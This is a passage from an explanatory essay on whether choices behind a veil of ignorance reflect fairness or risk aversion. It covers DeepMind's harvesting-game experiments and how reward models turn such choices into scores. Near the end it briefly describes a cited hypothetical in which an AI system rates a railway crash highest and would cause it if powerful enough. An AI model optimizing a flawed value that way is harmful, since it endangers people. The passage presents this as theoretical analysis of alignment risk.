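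Carelessness doesn't fully explain this. Students also rated how risky each of their choices was, and their ratings tracked the risks they had taken. Some of them may be willing to take different risks in different tasks.

The largest review, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found even weaker agreement between 358 measures of risk preference, using data from about 579,000 people. Its estimates of *reliability*, the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error, averaged 0.61 for self-ratings like the German question but only 0.25 for behavioral tasks like lottery choices. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was around 0.1 or lower. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites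 a common rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should have a correlation of at least 0.5.

### How noise creates a fairness effect

A noisy control for risk attitudes can make fairness appear to matter when it doesn't, as well as make the study less precise.

Suppose people's choices depend only on their caution. Each standard deviation of caution raises their tendency to choose equality by b. A fairness questionnaire, also scored in standard deviations, has a correlation of r with caution but no effect of its own. The researchers can't observe caution directly. They have a risk score that equals caution plus random error, with reliability k, so the score's variance is 1/k. A regression on both scores then gives fairness a coefficient of

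(br/k − br) / (1/k − r²) = br(1 − k) / (1 − kr²)

This is zero only if the risk score is perfect (k = 1) or fairness and caution are unrelated (r = 0). If r and k are both 0.5, the regression coefficient on fairness is about 0.29b, even though fairness has no effect. The next table keeps r at 0.5 and varies the reliability, k.

| Reliability of the risk score | Effect credited to caution (true value b) | Effect credited to fairness (true value 0) |
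|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.81b | 0.10b |
| 0.61 | 0.54b | 0.23b |
| 0.50 | 0.43b | 0.29b |
| 0.25 | 0.20b | 0.40b |
| No risk score | – | 0.50b |

At the reliability of a typical behavioral task, 0.25, researchers would give fairness twice as much credit as caution. Controlling for the risk score would remove only a fifth of the error they would make without it. *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) argues that a noisy control often does little to remove this kind of bias, and recommends using the noisy variable as the outcome instead. Here, researchers would check whether the fairness score predicts the risk score. Random error in an outcome makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, so this test can show that the two motives are correlated, but not how much each one contributes.

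A larger sample makes the false effect of fairness more likely to be statistically significant. If b is 0.4 standard deviations and r and k are both 0.5, a study of 100 people would usually fail to detect the effect, but a study of 1,000 would usually detect it.

How much this matters depends on r. Heufer and colleagues found no relation between their students' social preferences and their attitudes to risk, and if that holds generally, the false effect is small. But they had 40 lottery choices from each student. In a study with one short task, noise would also shrink the observed correlation: a true r of 0.5 would appear as 0.25 if the risk score had a reliability of 0.25. A weak correlation between fairness and risk scores therefore doesn't rule out the problem. And if cautious people care less about fairness, r is negative and the same error can hide a real effect.

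Noise also makes caution look less important overall. If b is 0.5 and the choices also have a standard deviation of 1, caution explains 25% of the variation in them. A risk score with a reliability of 0.25 would explain only about 6%, and the other 94% would still include variation that caution explains.

Subtracting a matched lottery doesn't have this weakness when researchers compare group averages, because random errors in the lottery choices tend to cancel out across people.

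### Using one measure to correct another

In 2019 the economists Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv published a remedy that requires measuring each person's caution twice. Both scores contain errors, but if those errors are unrelated, the scores vary together only because both reflect the person's caution. This shared variation (the covariance) therefore shows how much of the variation in each score comes from real differences in caution.

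Suppose again that b is 0.4 and each score has a reliability of 0.5. An ordinary regression on the first score alone divides that score's covariance with the choice, 0.4, by its variance, 2, and gives 0.2. The corrected method divides the second score's covariance with the choice, also 0.4, by the covariance of the two scores, 1, and gives the correct 0.4. The economists then swap the roles of the two scores and combine the results to use all the data. If they add the fairness questionnaire to the corrected regression, the questionnaire's false effect disappears.

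They applied the method to repeated paid surveys of students at the California Institute of Technology. One of their examples closely resembles the problem with fairness. Earlier experiments had found that women were less willing than men to enter competitions, even after researchers controlled for risk attitudes and overconfidence, and the remaining gap looked like a dislike of competition itself. When Gillen and his co-authors allowed for errors in measuring the controls, risk attitudes and overconfidence could explain the gap. Allowing for measurement errors also raised the correlations between different risk tasks. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that such errors may also explain the mixed evidence on whether people who are risk-averse in experiments behave more cautiously elsewhere.

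The correction only partly works if the two scores share an error. A student who misunderstands probabilities, or is in a reckless mood, may make the same mistake on two lists in one session. If half of the error variance in the example is common to both scores and r is 0.5, the corrected regression still attributes 0.20b to fairness, compared with 0.29b before the correction.

The two scores must also measure the same thing. Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that risk measures generally do, because the measures' reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed. It mattered far more whether two measures were of the same type and concerned the same area of life.

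Dividing the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be without random error. A rough calculation from averages raises the correlation between two behavioral tasks from 0.20 to 0.80 (0.20/0.25), but the correlation between a behavioral task and a self-rating only from 0.1 to about 0.26. These averages pool very different studies, but they suggest that two lottery tasks measure much the same thing, though with a lot of random error, whereas a lottery task and a survey question measure mostly different things. Researchers who want to use this correction should therefore pair two lottery tasks.

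Combining many measures is another way to reduce noise. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, a brain-imaging study, used a general risk score that psychologists had extracted from 39 measures. People's scores correlated at 0.85 over six months. But the statistical model separated this general score from a more specific one for choices in monetary lotteries, so even a reliable general score could miss some of the caution that affects a choice about money behind the veil.

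### From small gambles to whole societies

Even a perfectly reliable score might not give us a coefficient we could apply to a choice between societies. Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, tested whether the number of safe choices on Holt and Laury's list reflects a utility curve that flattens as income rises. They gave 72 people the list and then six sets of lotteries with prizes of 1, 16, 21 and 38.50 Australian dollars. In each set, people compared one lottery with two more spread-out lotteries that had the same average. A person whose curve flattens throughout should always reject the more spread-out lotteries.

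On the list, 69% of people looked risk-averse, but only 30% of the answers in the second part fit a flattening curve. People who made more safe choices on the list were no more likely to give such answers. Expected utility theory also requires each person to answer the same way in all six sets, because only the probabilities differed between them, but just two people did. Occasional slips could make many people fail such a strict test, so the change in the overall pattern of answers from set to set is better evidence against the theory.

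The economist Matthew Rabin identified a more basic problem in 2000. Suppose Ines owns 20,000 and prefers a sure 4 to a coin flip for 12 or 0. If she considers her total wealth after each result, she should be almost neutral to risk at such small stakes. Explaining her choice by the curvature of her utility would require a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 2,400. But someone with that coefficient would value an even chance of an income of 10,000 or 50,000 at about 10,003, and nobody is that cautious.

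Rabin showed that the problem doesn't depend on the formula for utility. If someone would refuse a coin flip to win 110 dollars or lose 100, however rich or poor she is, the 110 dollars she could gain must be worth no more to her than the 100 she could lose. Since her utility curve flattens as she gets richer, a dollar at the top of this 210-dollar range is worth at most 100/110 of a dollar at the bottom. The same is true of the next 210 dollars, and the next. By the time she is 10,500 dollars richer, an extra dollar is worth less than 1% of what it is worth to her now. Even unlimited wealth would then add no more to her utility than 2,310 dollars would at today's value. Each dollar she loses also hurts more than the last, and a loss of 1,680 dollars outweighs any possible gain, so she must refuse a coin flip that could cost her that much even if the prize is a billion dollars.

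Since hardly anyone would refuse that bet, something else must explain why people avoid small gambles. A common explanation is *loss aversion*, which means that people judge a gamble by its gains and losses relative to what they have now, and give losses more weight. The calculations for the Mannheim experiment avoided absurd coefficients by assuming that participants considered only the 12 euros in front of them. The resulting coefficient describes how someone treats a small gamble in isolation, so it gives us little reason to expect the same caution when she chooses what lifetime incomes a society should allow.

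People also tend to misweight probabilities, often by overweighting small ones. This matters behind the veil because the worst position may be rare. Suppose one person in a thousand has an income of 10,000 and everyone else has 50,000. With a coefficient of 2, a chooser who weights the odds correctly values this society at about 49,800. If she treats the one-in-a-thousand chance as one in a hundred, she values it at about 48,100. A researcher who assumed she weighted the odds correctly would estimate her coefficient at 4 instead of 2.

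A matched lottery would reproduce her mistake only if it used the same odds. A coin-flip task could miss it or show the opposite mistake, as in Xiamen, where most students behaved as if the good outcome were more likely than the bad one. If she were a planner who knew exactly who would be poor, she would have no odds to misjudge, so the figure of 4 would be a bad guide to how much she would give up to help them.

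## Experiments on choosing principles for an AI assistant

Gabriel proposed choosing principles for AI from behind a veil of ignorance, and a team based mainly at DeepMind later asked real people to do it. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) reported five online studies with 2,508 participants. They concluded that people behind the veil favored the worst-off because they were thinking about fairness, and that attitudes to risk had little influence on their choices. If so, developers could treat such choices as evidence of moral principles and not worry much about people like Ines. But the conclusion relies on a risk questionnaire and on explanations participants wrote after choosing.

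### The harvesting game

Each participant harvested trees in one of four fields, which ranged from very sparse to dense. Participants believed three other people worked the other fields, but these were computer bots. An AI assistant would add trees to some fields, and every tree in a participant's own field raised her bonus, up to £1.50.

Before the harvest, the participant chose a principle for the assistant. Under the prioritarian principle, the assistant would collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Under the maximization principle, it would collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields and so helping the players who already had the most. Participants in the control group knew their field when they chose, while those behind the veil learned it only afterwards.

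Suppose the fields would yield 4, 8, 20 and 30 trees without help. Under the prioritarian principle the assistant adds 6 trees to each of the two poorest fields, and under the maximization principle it adds 10 to each of the two richest. (These numbers are invented, but the choice has the same structure.)

| Principle | Harvests | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritarian | 10, 14, 20, 30 | 18.5 |
| Maximization | 4, 8, 30, 40 | 20.5 |

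Behind the veil, Ines picks the prioritarian principle to avoid the risk of a harvest of 4. She only has to be mildly risk-averse to do this, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion above about 0.4. Tom picks it too, because it makes the harvests more equal.

In the control group, Ines picks whichever principle helps her field. If all participants were like her, the control group would split about evenly, while everyone in the veil group would choose the prioritarian principle. So the veil could have a very large effect even if nobody cared about fairness.

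### What the veil changed

Weidinger and colleagues report the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't, and the ratio compares the odds behind the veil with the odds in the control group. If half of the control group chose the prioritarian principle, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72% chose it behind the veil, and a ratio of 9.3 would mean 90%. (These percentages are only a guide, because the statistical model also took account of which field each control participant had.)

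| Study | People analyzed | What was different | Choosing the prioritarian principle | Standing by the choice | Mentioning fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 776 | Larger sample | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time video game | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
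| 5 | 196 | Neutral labels for the principles | No clear difference | No clear difference | 2.4 |

The first study's estimate of 9.3 is a poor guide to the size of the effect, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 37.6. Studies 2 and 3 were much larger, and Weidinger and colleagues preregistered both, so those studies' estimates of 2.6 and 2.2 are more believable. In study 3, participants steered a figure around a small virtual world for a minute and harvested the trees themselves, so the effect doesn't depend on reading about an imaginary harvest.

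### Fear or fairness

After seeing the harvest, participants wrote why they had chosen their principle. Two raters, who didn't know which group each person was in, marked whether the explanation mentioned fairness, equality or equitability, and a third rater settled disagreements. Participants then answered questions about their attitudes to risk and their politics.

Among people behind the veil in study 1, mentions of fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in choices, risk attitudes explained 6.5%, and political orientation explained 2.5% or less. The other studies showed a similar pattern.

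The two percentages, 51.2% and 6.5%, measure how well differences between people predict their choices, so the gap between them can't rule out a motive that everyone shares. If everybody's coefficient of relative risk aversion were between 1 and 3, that alone would lead them all to choose the prioritarian principle in the example above. Any remaining variation in their choices would come from mistakes and careless answers, which risk attitudes wouldn't explain.

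The questionnaire is also a noisy measure of how cautious people are in this game. If the risk score has a correlation of 0.4 with that caution, which is optimistic for a survey question, caution could account for 40% of the variation in choices while the score accounted for only about 6%.

Mentions of fairness have the opposite problem, because people can use them to justify a choice they made for another reason. Suppose 60 people in 100 choose the prioritarian principle purely out of caution. When asked why, 48 of them cite fairness, as do 5 of the 40 who chose maximization. On the measure Weidinger and colleagues used, mentions of fairness would explain about 52% of the variation, even though fairness influenced no one's choice.

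One participant's explanation shows how hard the answers are to classify. The participant said they hadn't known whether they would get a field with more or fewer trees, then added, "I figured I might as well make it more fair for everyone." Either risk aversion or concern for fairness could have led someone to write that.

Still, the explanations probably contain some information about motives. Participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than the control group did, even in study 5, where the veil had no clear effect on which principle they chose. If people mentioned fairness only to justify a prioritarian choice, we would expect the two to rise together. Participants behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they thought they were playing with people than when they knew they were playing with bots (odds ratio 1.7).

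### Bots and neutral labels

None of the studies included a matched lottery, the control that both Hörisch and Heufer et al. used to measure each person's risk aversion. Study 4 comes closest, because its participants knew that the other three players were bots, so nobody else could gain or lose from the choice. The veil still made participants more likely to choose the prioritarian principle.

Self-protection would explain this, since a participant playing with bots can still draw the worst field. Habit might also explain it, because people used to helping whoever is worst-off may do the same for a bot, especially when the instructions call it "disadvantaged". Mentions of fairness still explained 29.8% of the variation in choices in this study, compared with 8.9% for risk attitudes. That fits the habit explanation, but it also makes mentions of fairness look less reliable as a measure, because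 they predicted choices even when there was nobody to treat unfairly.

To find out what the other people added, we would want to compare the share of participants who chose the prioritarian principle behind the veil when they believed in human partners with the share who chose it when they knew about the bots. In their paper, Weidinger and colleagues make that comparison for mentions of fairness but not for the choices themselves. The odds ratios give no sign that human partners made the veil's effect stronger. The confidence interval in study 4 runs from 1.4 to 16.8, which includes the estimates from all three earlier studies. (The data are public, so other researchers could make the comparison.)

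Study 5, however, suggests that Ines's motive did not produce the earlier results. Participants saw the same bar charts of the harvests, but the principles were labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of being described. Ines needs only the bar charts to see which principle protects her, so if her motive had produced the earlier results, the veil should have had the same effect here. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant effect (p = 0.21). They think people need a description in words before they start to reason morally about the options. Participants might also have inferred from the descriptions which answer would look good. An effect of wording would not be surprising, since students in an experiment by Traub and colleagues ranked the same gamble differently when its description mentioned incomes.

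But study 5 was small. Study 4 produced a very wide interval even though it had slightly more participants, so a study the size of study 5 would usually miss an effect as modest as those in studies 2 and 3. Finding no effect in study 5 is therefore weak evidence against caution as the explanation.

### Standing by the choice

The best evidence for fairness comes from another part of the experiment. After the harvest, each participant got a new field at random and said which principle she would choose for another round. Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in people who had received help under their chosen principle but would get none under it in their new field. In study 2, these shares stood by their original choice:

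| First choice and new position | Veil | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the prioritarian principle, now has a rich field | 66% | 30% |
| Chose the maximization principle, now has a poor field | 29% | 33% |

Once Ines knew she had a rich field, she would no longer fear having a poor one and would prefer to get the assistant's help herself, so she would not be among the 66%. Tom would still choose the prioritarian principle. A wish to seem consistent might keep some people from changing their minds, but it should affect people who chose either principle, and only 29% of the veil participants who had chosen maximization stuck with it.

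The comparison with the control group is less informative because the control participants in the first row already knew they had a poor field when they chose the prioritarian principle. Many of them presumably chose it because it paid them more, and then switched for the same reason. The gap between 66% and 30% therefore partly reflects who initially chose the principle, rather than a change in people's values.

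The second round was also hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by standing by a principle. And they had just explained their first choice in writing, which may have made it awkward for someone who had called the prioritarian principle fair to abandon it.

Weidinger and colleagues found that people behind the veil who mentioned fairness were more likely to stand by their choice, with odds ratios of 7.6, 4.8 and 3.3 in the first three studies. They take this as evidence that reasoning about fairness leads to more stable principles. But people who mentioned fairness had mostly chosen the prioritarian principle, and people who chose that principle were more likely to stand by it. From the percentages in the table, the odds ratio for having chosen it is (66/34)/(29/71), or about 4.8, the same as the figure for mentioning fairness in study 2. Once we know which principle someone chose, knowing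 whether they mentioned fairness might therefore add little. Comparing only people who made the same first choice would test this.

The results make it unlikely that all the participants were like Ines, since so many kept a principle that no longer protected them. But the results don't show that fairness mattered more than caution in the original choice, because someone can choose a principle out of caution, come to see it as fair, and sincerely stand by it later.

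### When the veil favors the greater good

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found, in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, that the veil of ignorance moves people towards choosing the greatest total benefit, even at the expense of those who lose. They tested this with a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity, a policy for self-driving cars and the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one person into the path of a runaway trolley would save five others.

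In the footbridge experiment, participants first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six people, and said what they would want from a purely self-interested point of view. Pushing gave them a five-in-six chance of living, compared with one in six for not pushing. They then judged the ordinary dilemma, in which they were not one of the six. They were more likely to approve of pushing than people who judged the ordinary dilemma without doing the first exercise.

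This doesn't contradict the harvesting studies, because the options are different. In the footbridge dilemma somebody dies either way, so the worst position is equally bad under both options and maximin ranks them equally. Risk aversion doesn't matter either, because the only possible results are life and death, and anyone who wants to live prefers the better odds, whatever their attitude to risk. In the harvesting game, by contrast, people have to give up some of the total to improve the worst position.

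The same is true of a later experiment about ventilators. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) asked participants who should get a hospital's last ventilator, a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whoever got it would live to 80. Someone behind the veil, with an even chance of being either patient, would die at 25 or 80 if the older patient got the ventilator, and at 65 or 80 if the younger one did. Saving the younger patient gives a longer life on average and a better worst case, so a cautious person and a person who wants to save the most years would both choose it. Considering the veil first made participants more favorable to saving the younger patient and reversed older participants' opposition.

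These experiments therefore can't show whether people would give up part of the total for the sake of the worst-off. Their advantage over the harvesting studies is that they have separate questions about self-interest and morality. The first is what you would want for yourself behind the veil, and the second is what is right when you have nothing at stake.

The first answer may still influence the second. *Moral Decision Making*, a 2021 review, objects that the instructions told people to be selfish, so those who chose the greater good may just have been choosing the best odds for themselves. That is plainly true of the first answer, but the second isn't necessarily selfish. In one of the self-driving car experiments, some participants imagined a one-in-ten chance of being the passenger and a nine-in-ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians, while others imagined the reverse odds. The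 first group later gave more support to cars that save the most people.

Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to impartial thinking, since only the first group had an equal chance of being each person. But self-interest favored the pedestrians in the first group and the passenger in the second, so both groups may have carried their selfish answers into their moral judgments. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring (a pull towards an earlier answer) can't explain their effects, but the reversed odds alone do not rule it out.

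### Self-driving cars

Martin, Kusev and Van Schaik (2021) gave people even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian in a self-driving car crash. This removes self-interest from the choice, because if the car kills either the passenger or the pedestrians, the chooser has a one-half chance of surviving whichever rule it follows. These participants were more favorable to cars that save the most people, and more willing to buy one, than people who saw the crash only from the passenger's seat. The difference shows the effect of removing the passengers' strong selfish reason to object to such cars, not a preference for the worst-off.

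In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023) added an option based on maximin. They asked 239 Italians how a car should respond when about to hit three pedestrians, and showed them each person's chance of survival. The options had neutral names.

| Option | Passenger | Pedestrian 1 | Pedestrian 2 | Pedestrian 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the passenger | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% | 50% |
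| Minimize deaths | 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 74.5% |
| Maximin | 42% | 38% | 38% | 90% | 52% |

In the first version, participants saw the four sets of chances but not which person each belonged to. About 64% chose to minimize deaths and 33% chose maximin. In the second version, they saw which person each set belonged to but still didn't know which person they would be, and the figures were 52% and 42%.

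If a participant is equally likely to be each of the four people, choosing maximin over the option that minimizes deaths cuts her own chance of survival from 74.5% to 52%, though Bruno and colleagues describe maximin's expected value as only just lower. Ordinary caution can't justify that choice, because a cautious person who wants to live should take the better odds. A third of the participants chose maximin anyway, perhaps because they thought it wrong to leave one person with a 1% chance of survival, which would be a concern for *ex ante* fairness.

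Selfishness could also explain the choice, though only with an unusual kind of caution. A participant might dread finding out that she is the person with a 1% chance, and accept worse odds overall to avoid it. The observer that Grant and his co-authors described could choose this way, because that observer treats the risk of being an unlucky person as separate from the risks in that person's life. Some participants may also have had trouble combining the chances, although Bruno and colleagues excluded 12 people who failed a basic test of percentages.

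Participants shifted towards maximin in the second version even though their own prospects hadn't changed. They had only learned which chances belonged to the passenger and which to the pedestrians. Caution about their own survival gives them no reason to respond to that, so something about the roles may have changed how they saw the problem. But everyone answered the two versions in the same order, so some people may have changed their minds after thinking about it for longer.

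### Voting without a veil

DeepMind researchers had also tried to learn principles of distribution without a veil. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to design a rule that people would vote for. Groups of four played an investment game in which one player received 10 coins per round and the other three each received between 2 and 10. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them. The players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted, knowing exactly how rich or poor they were.

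Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and three poorer players have 2 coins each and contribute 1 each. The fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8. A libertarian rule pays each player in proportion to the coins they put in, so the rich player gets 8 and the others get 1.6 each. A liberal egalitarian rule pays each player in proportion to the share of their own coins they put in. Everyone gave half, so everyone gets 3.2.

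The AI system's rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their money. It won 66.2% of votes against an equal division of the fund, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

The rule compensates people who start out poor, but that doesn't show that the voters wanted to help the disadvantaged. Koster and colleagues had found in pilot studies that the best predictor of a vote was the voter's own payout relative to the coins they received, so they trained the system on simulated voters who considered nothing else. In the example, the three poorer voters prefer 3.2 coins to 1.6, and they outnumber the rich one. Training can therefore produce a rule that looks fair even if no simulated voter cares about fairness.

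The poorer players' self-interest does not fully explain the rule's success. The rule also beat the liberal egalitarian one when all four players received the same amount and there was no poor majority. When Koster and colleagues tested a rival rule that paid out mainly to the poorer players, the rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and most people voted against it.

When people know their positions, they no longer fear an unlucky draw, but they can also act on the self-interest that the veil was meant to remove. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the method that begins with random rules and improves them over about seven rounds of voting by new groups of people. This version depends less on the researchers' ideas of a good rule, but it still learns from votes, which don't include people's reasons.

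### Replications and follow-ups

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the harvesting studies with human participants. The researchers said in PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* that they would like to see whether the results hold in other cultures and for other uses of AI. Gabriel had already suggested that people behind the veil would probably choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial product and a system that helps run public services. Weidinger and colleagues also recommend offering more than two principles, including one that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximizes the total. Groups in the experiments by Frohlich and his co-authors preferred a principle of that kind, but the harvesting game did not offer it.

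In the closest recent follow-up, *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents based on large language models instead of people. Like the human groups, the agents mostly chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum, and they agreed on this more often than people had. The results depended on which model the researchers used and on the language in which they described the agents' personas.

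An AI agent in such an experiment has no income to lose, so its choice can't show how much of a human's choice comes from fear. The agent may repeat arguments in its training data from people who wanted insurance, wanted fairness, or had read Rawls.

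## What AI training does with mixed preference data

Developers can't train an AI system directly on the principle behind a person's choice, because they have only the choice. A reward model's scores reflect how often people picked each option, so if Ines and Tom pick the same options, their choices produce the same scores.

### How choices become scores

The hidden-strength formula behind most reward models is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If options A and B have scores s_A and s_B (the logarithms of their strengths), the probability that a person picks A is

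P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. If n out of N people picked A over B, the best fit sets the predicted probability of choosing A to n/N, so A's score minus B's score is ln(n/(N − n)). The calculation uses nothing else about those n people. In practice, the reward model is a large neural network that takes a description of each option as input and outputs its score, so it can also score options that nobody has compared.

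Even the size of a score difference is ambiguous. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) uses a formula of the same shape for choices between a risky option and a safer one, but multiplies the difference in value by the chooser's sensitivity to it. Suppose people value A 1 point above B. If their sensitivity is 1, 73% pick A. If they are tired and their sensitivity is only 0.5, 62% do. A reward model fitted in the usual way would then give a difference of 0.5, as if they preferred A less strongly.

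### When the motives give different advice

Suppose a developer trains one reward model on people like Ines and another on people like Tom. People in Ines's group are selfish and value a division at their average payoff minus a quarter of the gap between their own possible payoffs. People in Tom's group are neutral to risk and instead subtract a quarter of the gap between what each person gets. Behind a veil that gives everyone an even chance of either position, the two gaps are equal, so both groups value 12 and 0 at 6 − 3 = 3 and prefer 4 and 4, which they value at 4. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, about 73% of each group will pick 4 and 4. The groups also match on every other division they could face behind this veil, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

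Each group then chooses between a sure 4 for each person and a common gamble, in which one coin flip gives everyone 12 or everyone 0.

| Option | Value to Ines's group | Value to Tom's group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0, behind the veil | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone gets 12 or everyone gets 0 | 3 | 6 |

Ines's group refuses the gamble and Tom's accepts it. A farming cooperative faces a similar choice if its members must decide together whether to plant a new crop that will do well or badly for everyone, depending on the weather. An assistant trained on the veil choices has no evidence about which advice its users would want.

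The assistant will still give some answer. To see where it could come from, suppose the reward model scores each option as

average payoff − a × (half the spread of a person's own payoffs) − b × (half the gap between people)

The veil choices fix a + b at 0.5 but don't determine a or b separately. The common gamble involves no gap, so its score is 6 − 6a, and the model recommends it over the sure 4 whenever a is below one third. Developers often add a penalty for large weights to stop a model from fitting noise. If the penalty is on the sum of the squared weights, the model fits the choices with the smallest penalty when a and b are both 0.25. The gamble then scores 4.5, so the model gives the advice Tom's group wants even if everyone in the data is like Ines. A real neural network doesn't have such simple weights, but its answer would still depend on its design and earlier training as well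 as on the choices.

Including common gambles in the data would reveal the difference between the two groups, but pooling their answers could hide it. Under the same formula, 27% of Ines's group and 88% of Tom's would accept the gamble. If the groups are the same size, 57% of people overall would accept, and the reward model would give the gamble a lead of 0.3. The gamble would look like a choice that people hardly care about, although most people in both groups have a clear preference.

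### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have assumed that people understand their options. Suppose a third person, Omar, is selfish and neutral to risk, but treats an even chance of winning as a one-in-four chance. He values a division of h and l at h/4 + 3l/4, as Ines and Tom do, and the common gamble at 3, as Ines does. But if someone explained the odds to him, he would want to take the gamble. An assistant that copies Ines's caution respects her preference, but it would be repeating a mistake if it copied Omar's.

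In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this problem is completely general. They separate a person's *reward function*, what the person wants, from the decision procedure that turns those wants into actions. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because some decision procedure would produce that behavior regardless of the reward function. So even if we knew everything Omar would ever do, we couldn't rule out any account of what he wants without assuming something about how he decides.

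Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't just pick the simplest explanation of Omar's behavior, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that he wants nothing and merely behaves as he does. Another is that he is perfectly rational and his only goal is to perform the actions he performs. We can also reverse any sensible explanation without making it much more complicated, so that he wants the opposite of what we thought and always chooses the worst way to get it. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to include the details of his mistakes. For example, people will pay more or less for a product after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

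They conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as deciding sensibly. Observation alone can't supply these. For example, assuming that people understand a coin flip would rule out Omar.

Observers can still tell Ines from Tom despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the problem of flawed choosers from an older one, in which several reward functions fit a rational person's behavior in one setting, but observing that person in more settings can separate them. Ines and Tom mostly pose the older problem, and Omar poses the new one. The Bradley–Terry model makes its own strong normative assumption, that people choose according to their values apart from random errors. Omar makes the same mistake every time rather than at random, so the reward model learns it as a preference.

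Later research has mostly tried to find assumptions that work. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated goals and decision-making flaws together, studying language models instead of people. The models played three games in which self-interest conflicts with the good of the group. The researchers assumed that a model's goals might include its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment, and that its flaws might include looking only one step ahead, repeating its last move or occasionally choosing at random. Allowing for these flaws predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning, and estimates from one game helped to predict behavior in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard tests did not consistently help to predict behavior. The method can work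 because the researchers listed the possible goals and flaws in advance, but a flaw missing from the list could still be mistaken for a goal.

A standard formula for risk can also fail when researchers combine it with random errors. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, cite a 2018 result by the economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester. Suppose a person with constant relative risk aversion chooses between a sure 4 and a coin flip for 12 or 2, and her sensitivity to differences in utility is 50. A coefficient of 1.8 predicts that she will choose the sure 4 83% of the time, and a coefficient of 3 predicts 84%. With a coefficient of 10, the prediction falls to 50%, the same as if she were indifferent, even though she is much more risk averse. The utilities all shrink towards zero as the coefficient grows, so the random errors outweigh the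 difference between them. A researcher who sees her choose the safe option five times in six can't tell a moderate coefficient from a high one.

Another line of work examines how much harm a small error in a learned score can do. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The system gives the first three settings the same ratings as people do but rates the crash 1, so it will cause the crash if it is powerful enough to get what it values most. This proves that such value functions can exist, though it isn't evidence that training tends to produce them. It also shows why a reward model that correctly predicts every choice behind a veil could still be dangerous if a system optimizes its score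 in common gambles.

### How often the problem arises in practice

Few of the comparisons that developers collect resemble a choice behind a veil of ignorance. A rater usually picks the more helpful, accurate or polite of two answers to an ordinary request. Neither answer mentions a lottery or divides money between people, so there is often no chance to confuse caution with fairness. This confusion arises most directly when developers deliberately use choices about distribution to find principles, as the DeepMind researchers did with their harvesting game.

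Preference data can also mix risk aversion with fairness concern less visibly. Suppose a rater compares two answers about a medicine. The bolder answer would help nine users in ten a lot and harm the tenth, while the more careful one would help everyone a little. The rater may prefer the careful answer because she imagines being the user and fears the harm, or because she thinks no user should be harmed for the others' benefit. She could also be worried about blame. An assistant gives similar answers to many people, so even a comparison about one user's question can affect how benefits and harms are distributed across a population.

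Developers train models on written principles as well as comparisons. Anthropic, for example, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Written principles can specify a motive that a choice alone doesn't reveal. Developers can write that a model should be careful with a user's savings, or that it should give priority to the worst-off even when nobody faces any risk.

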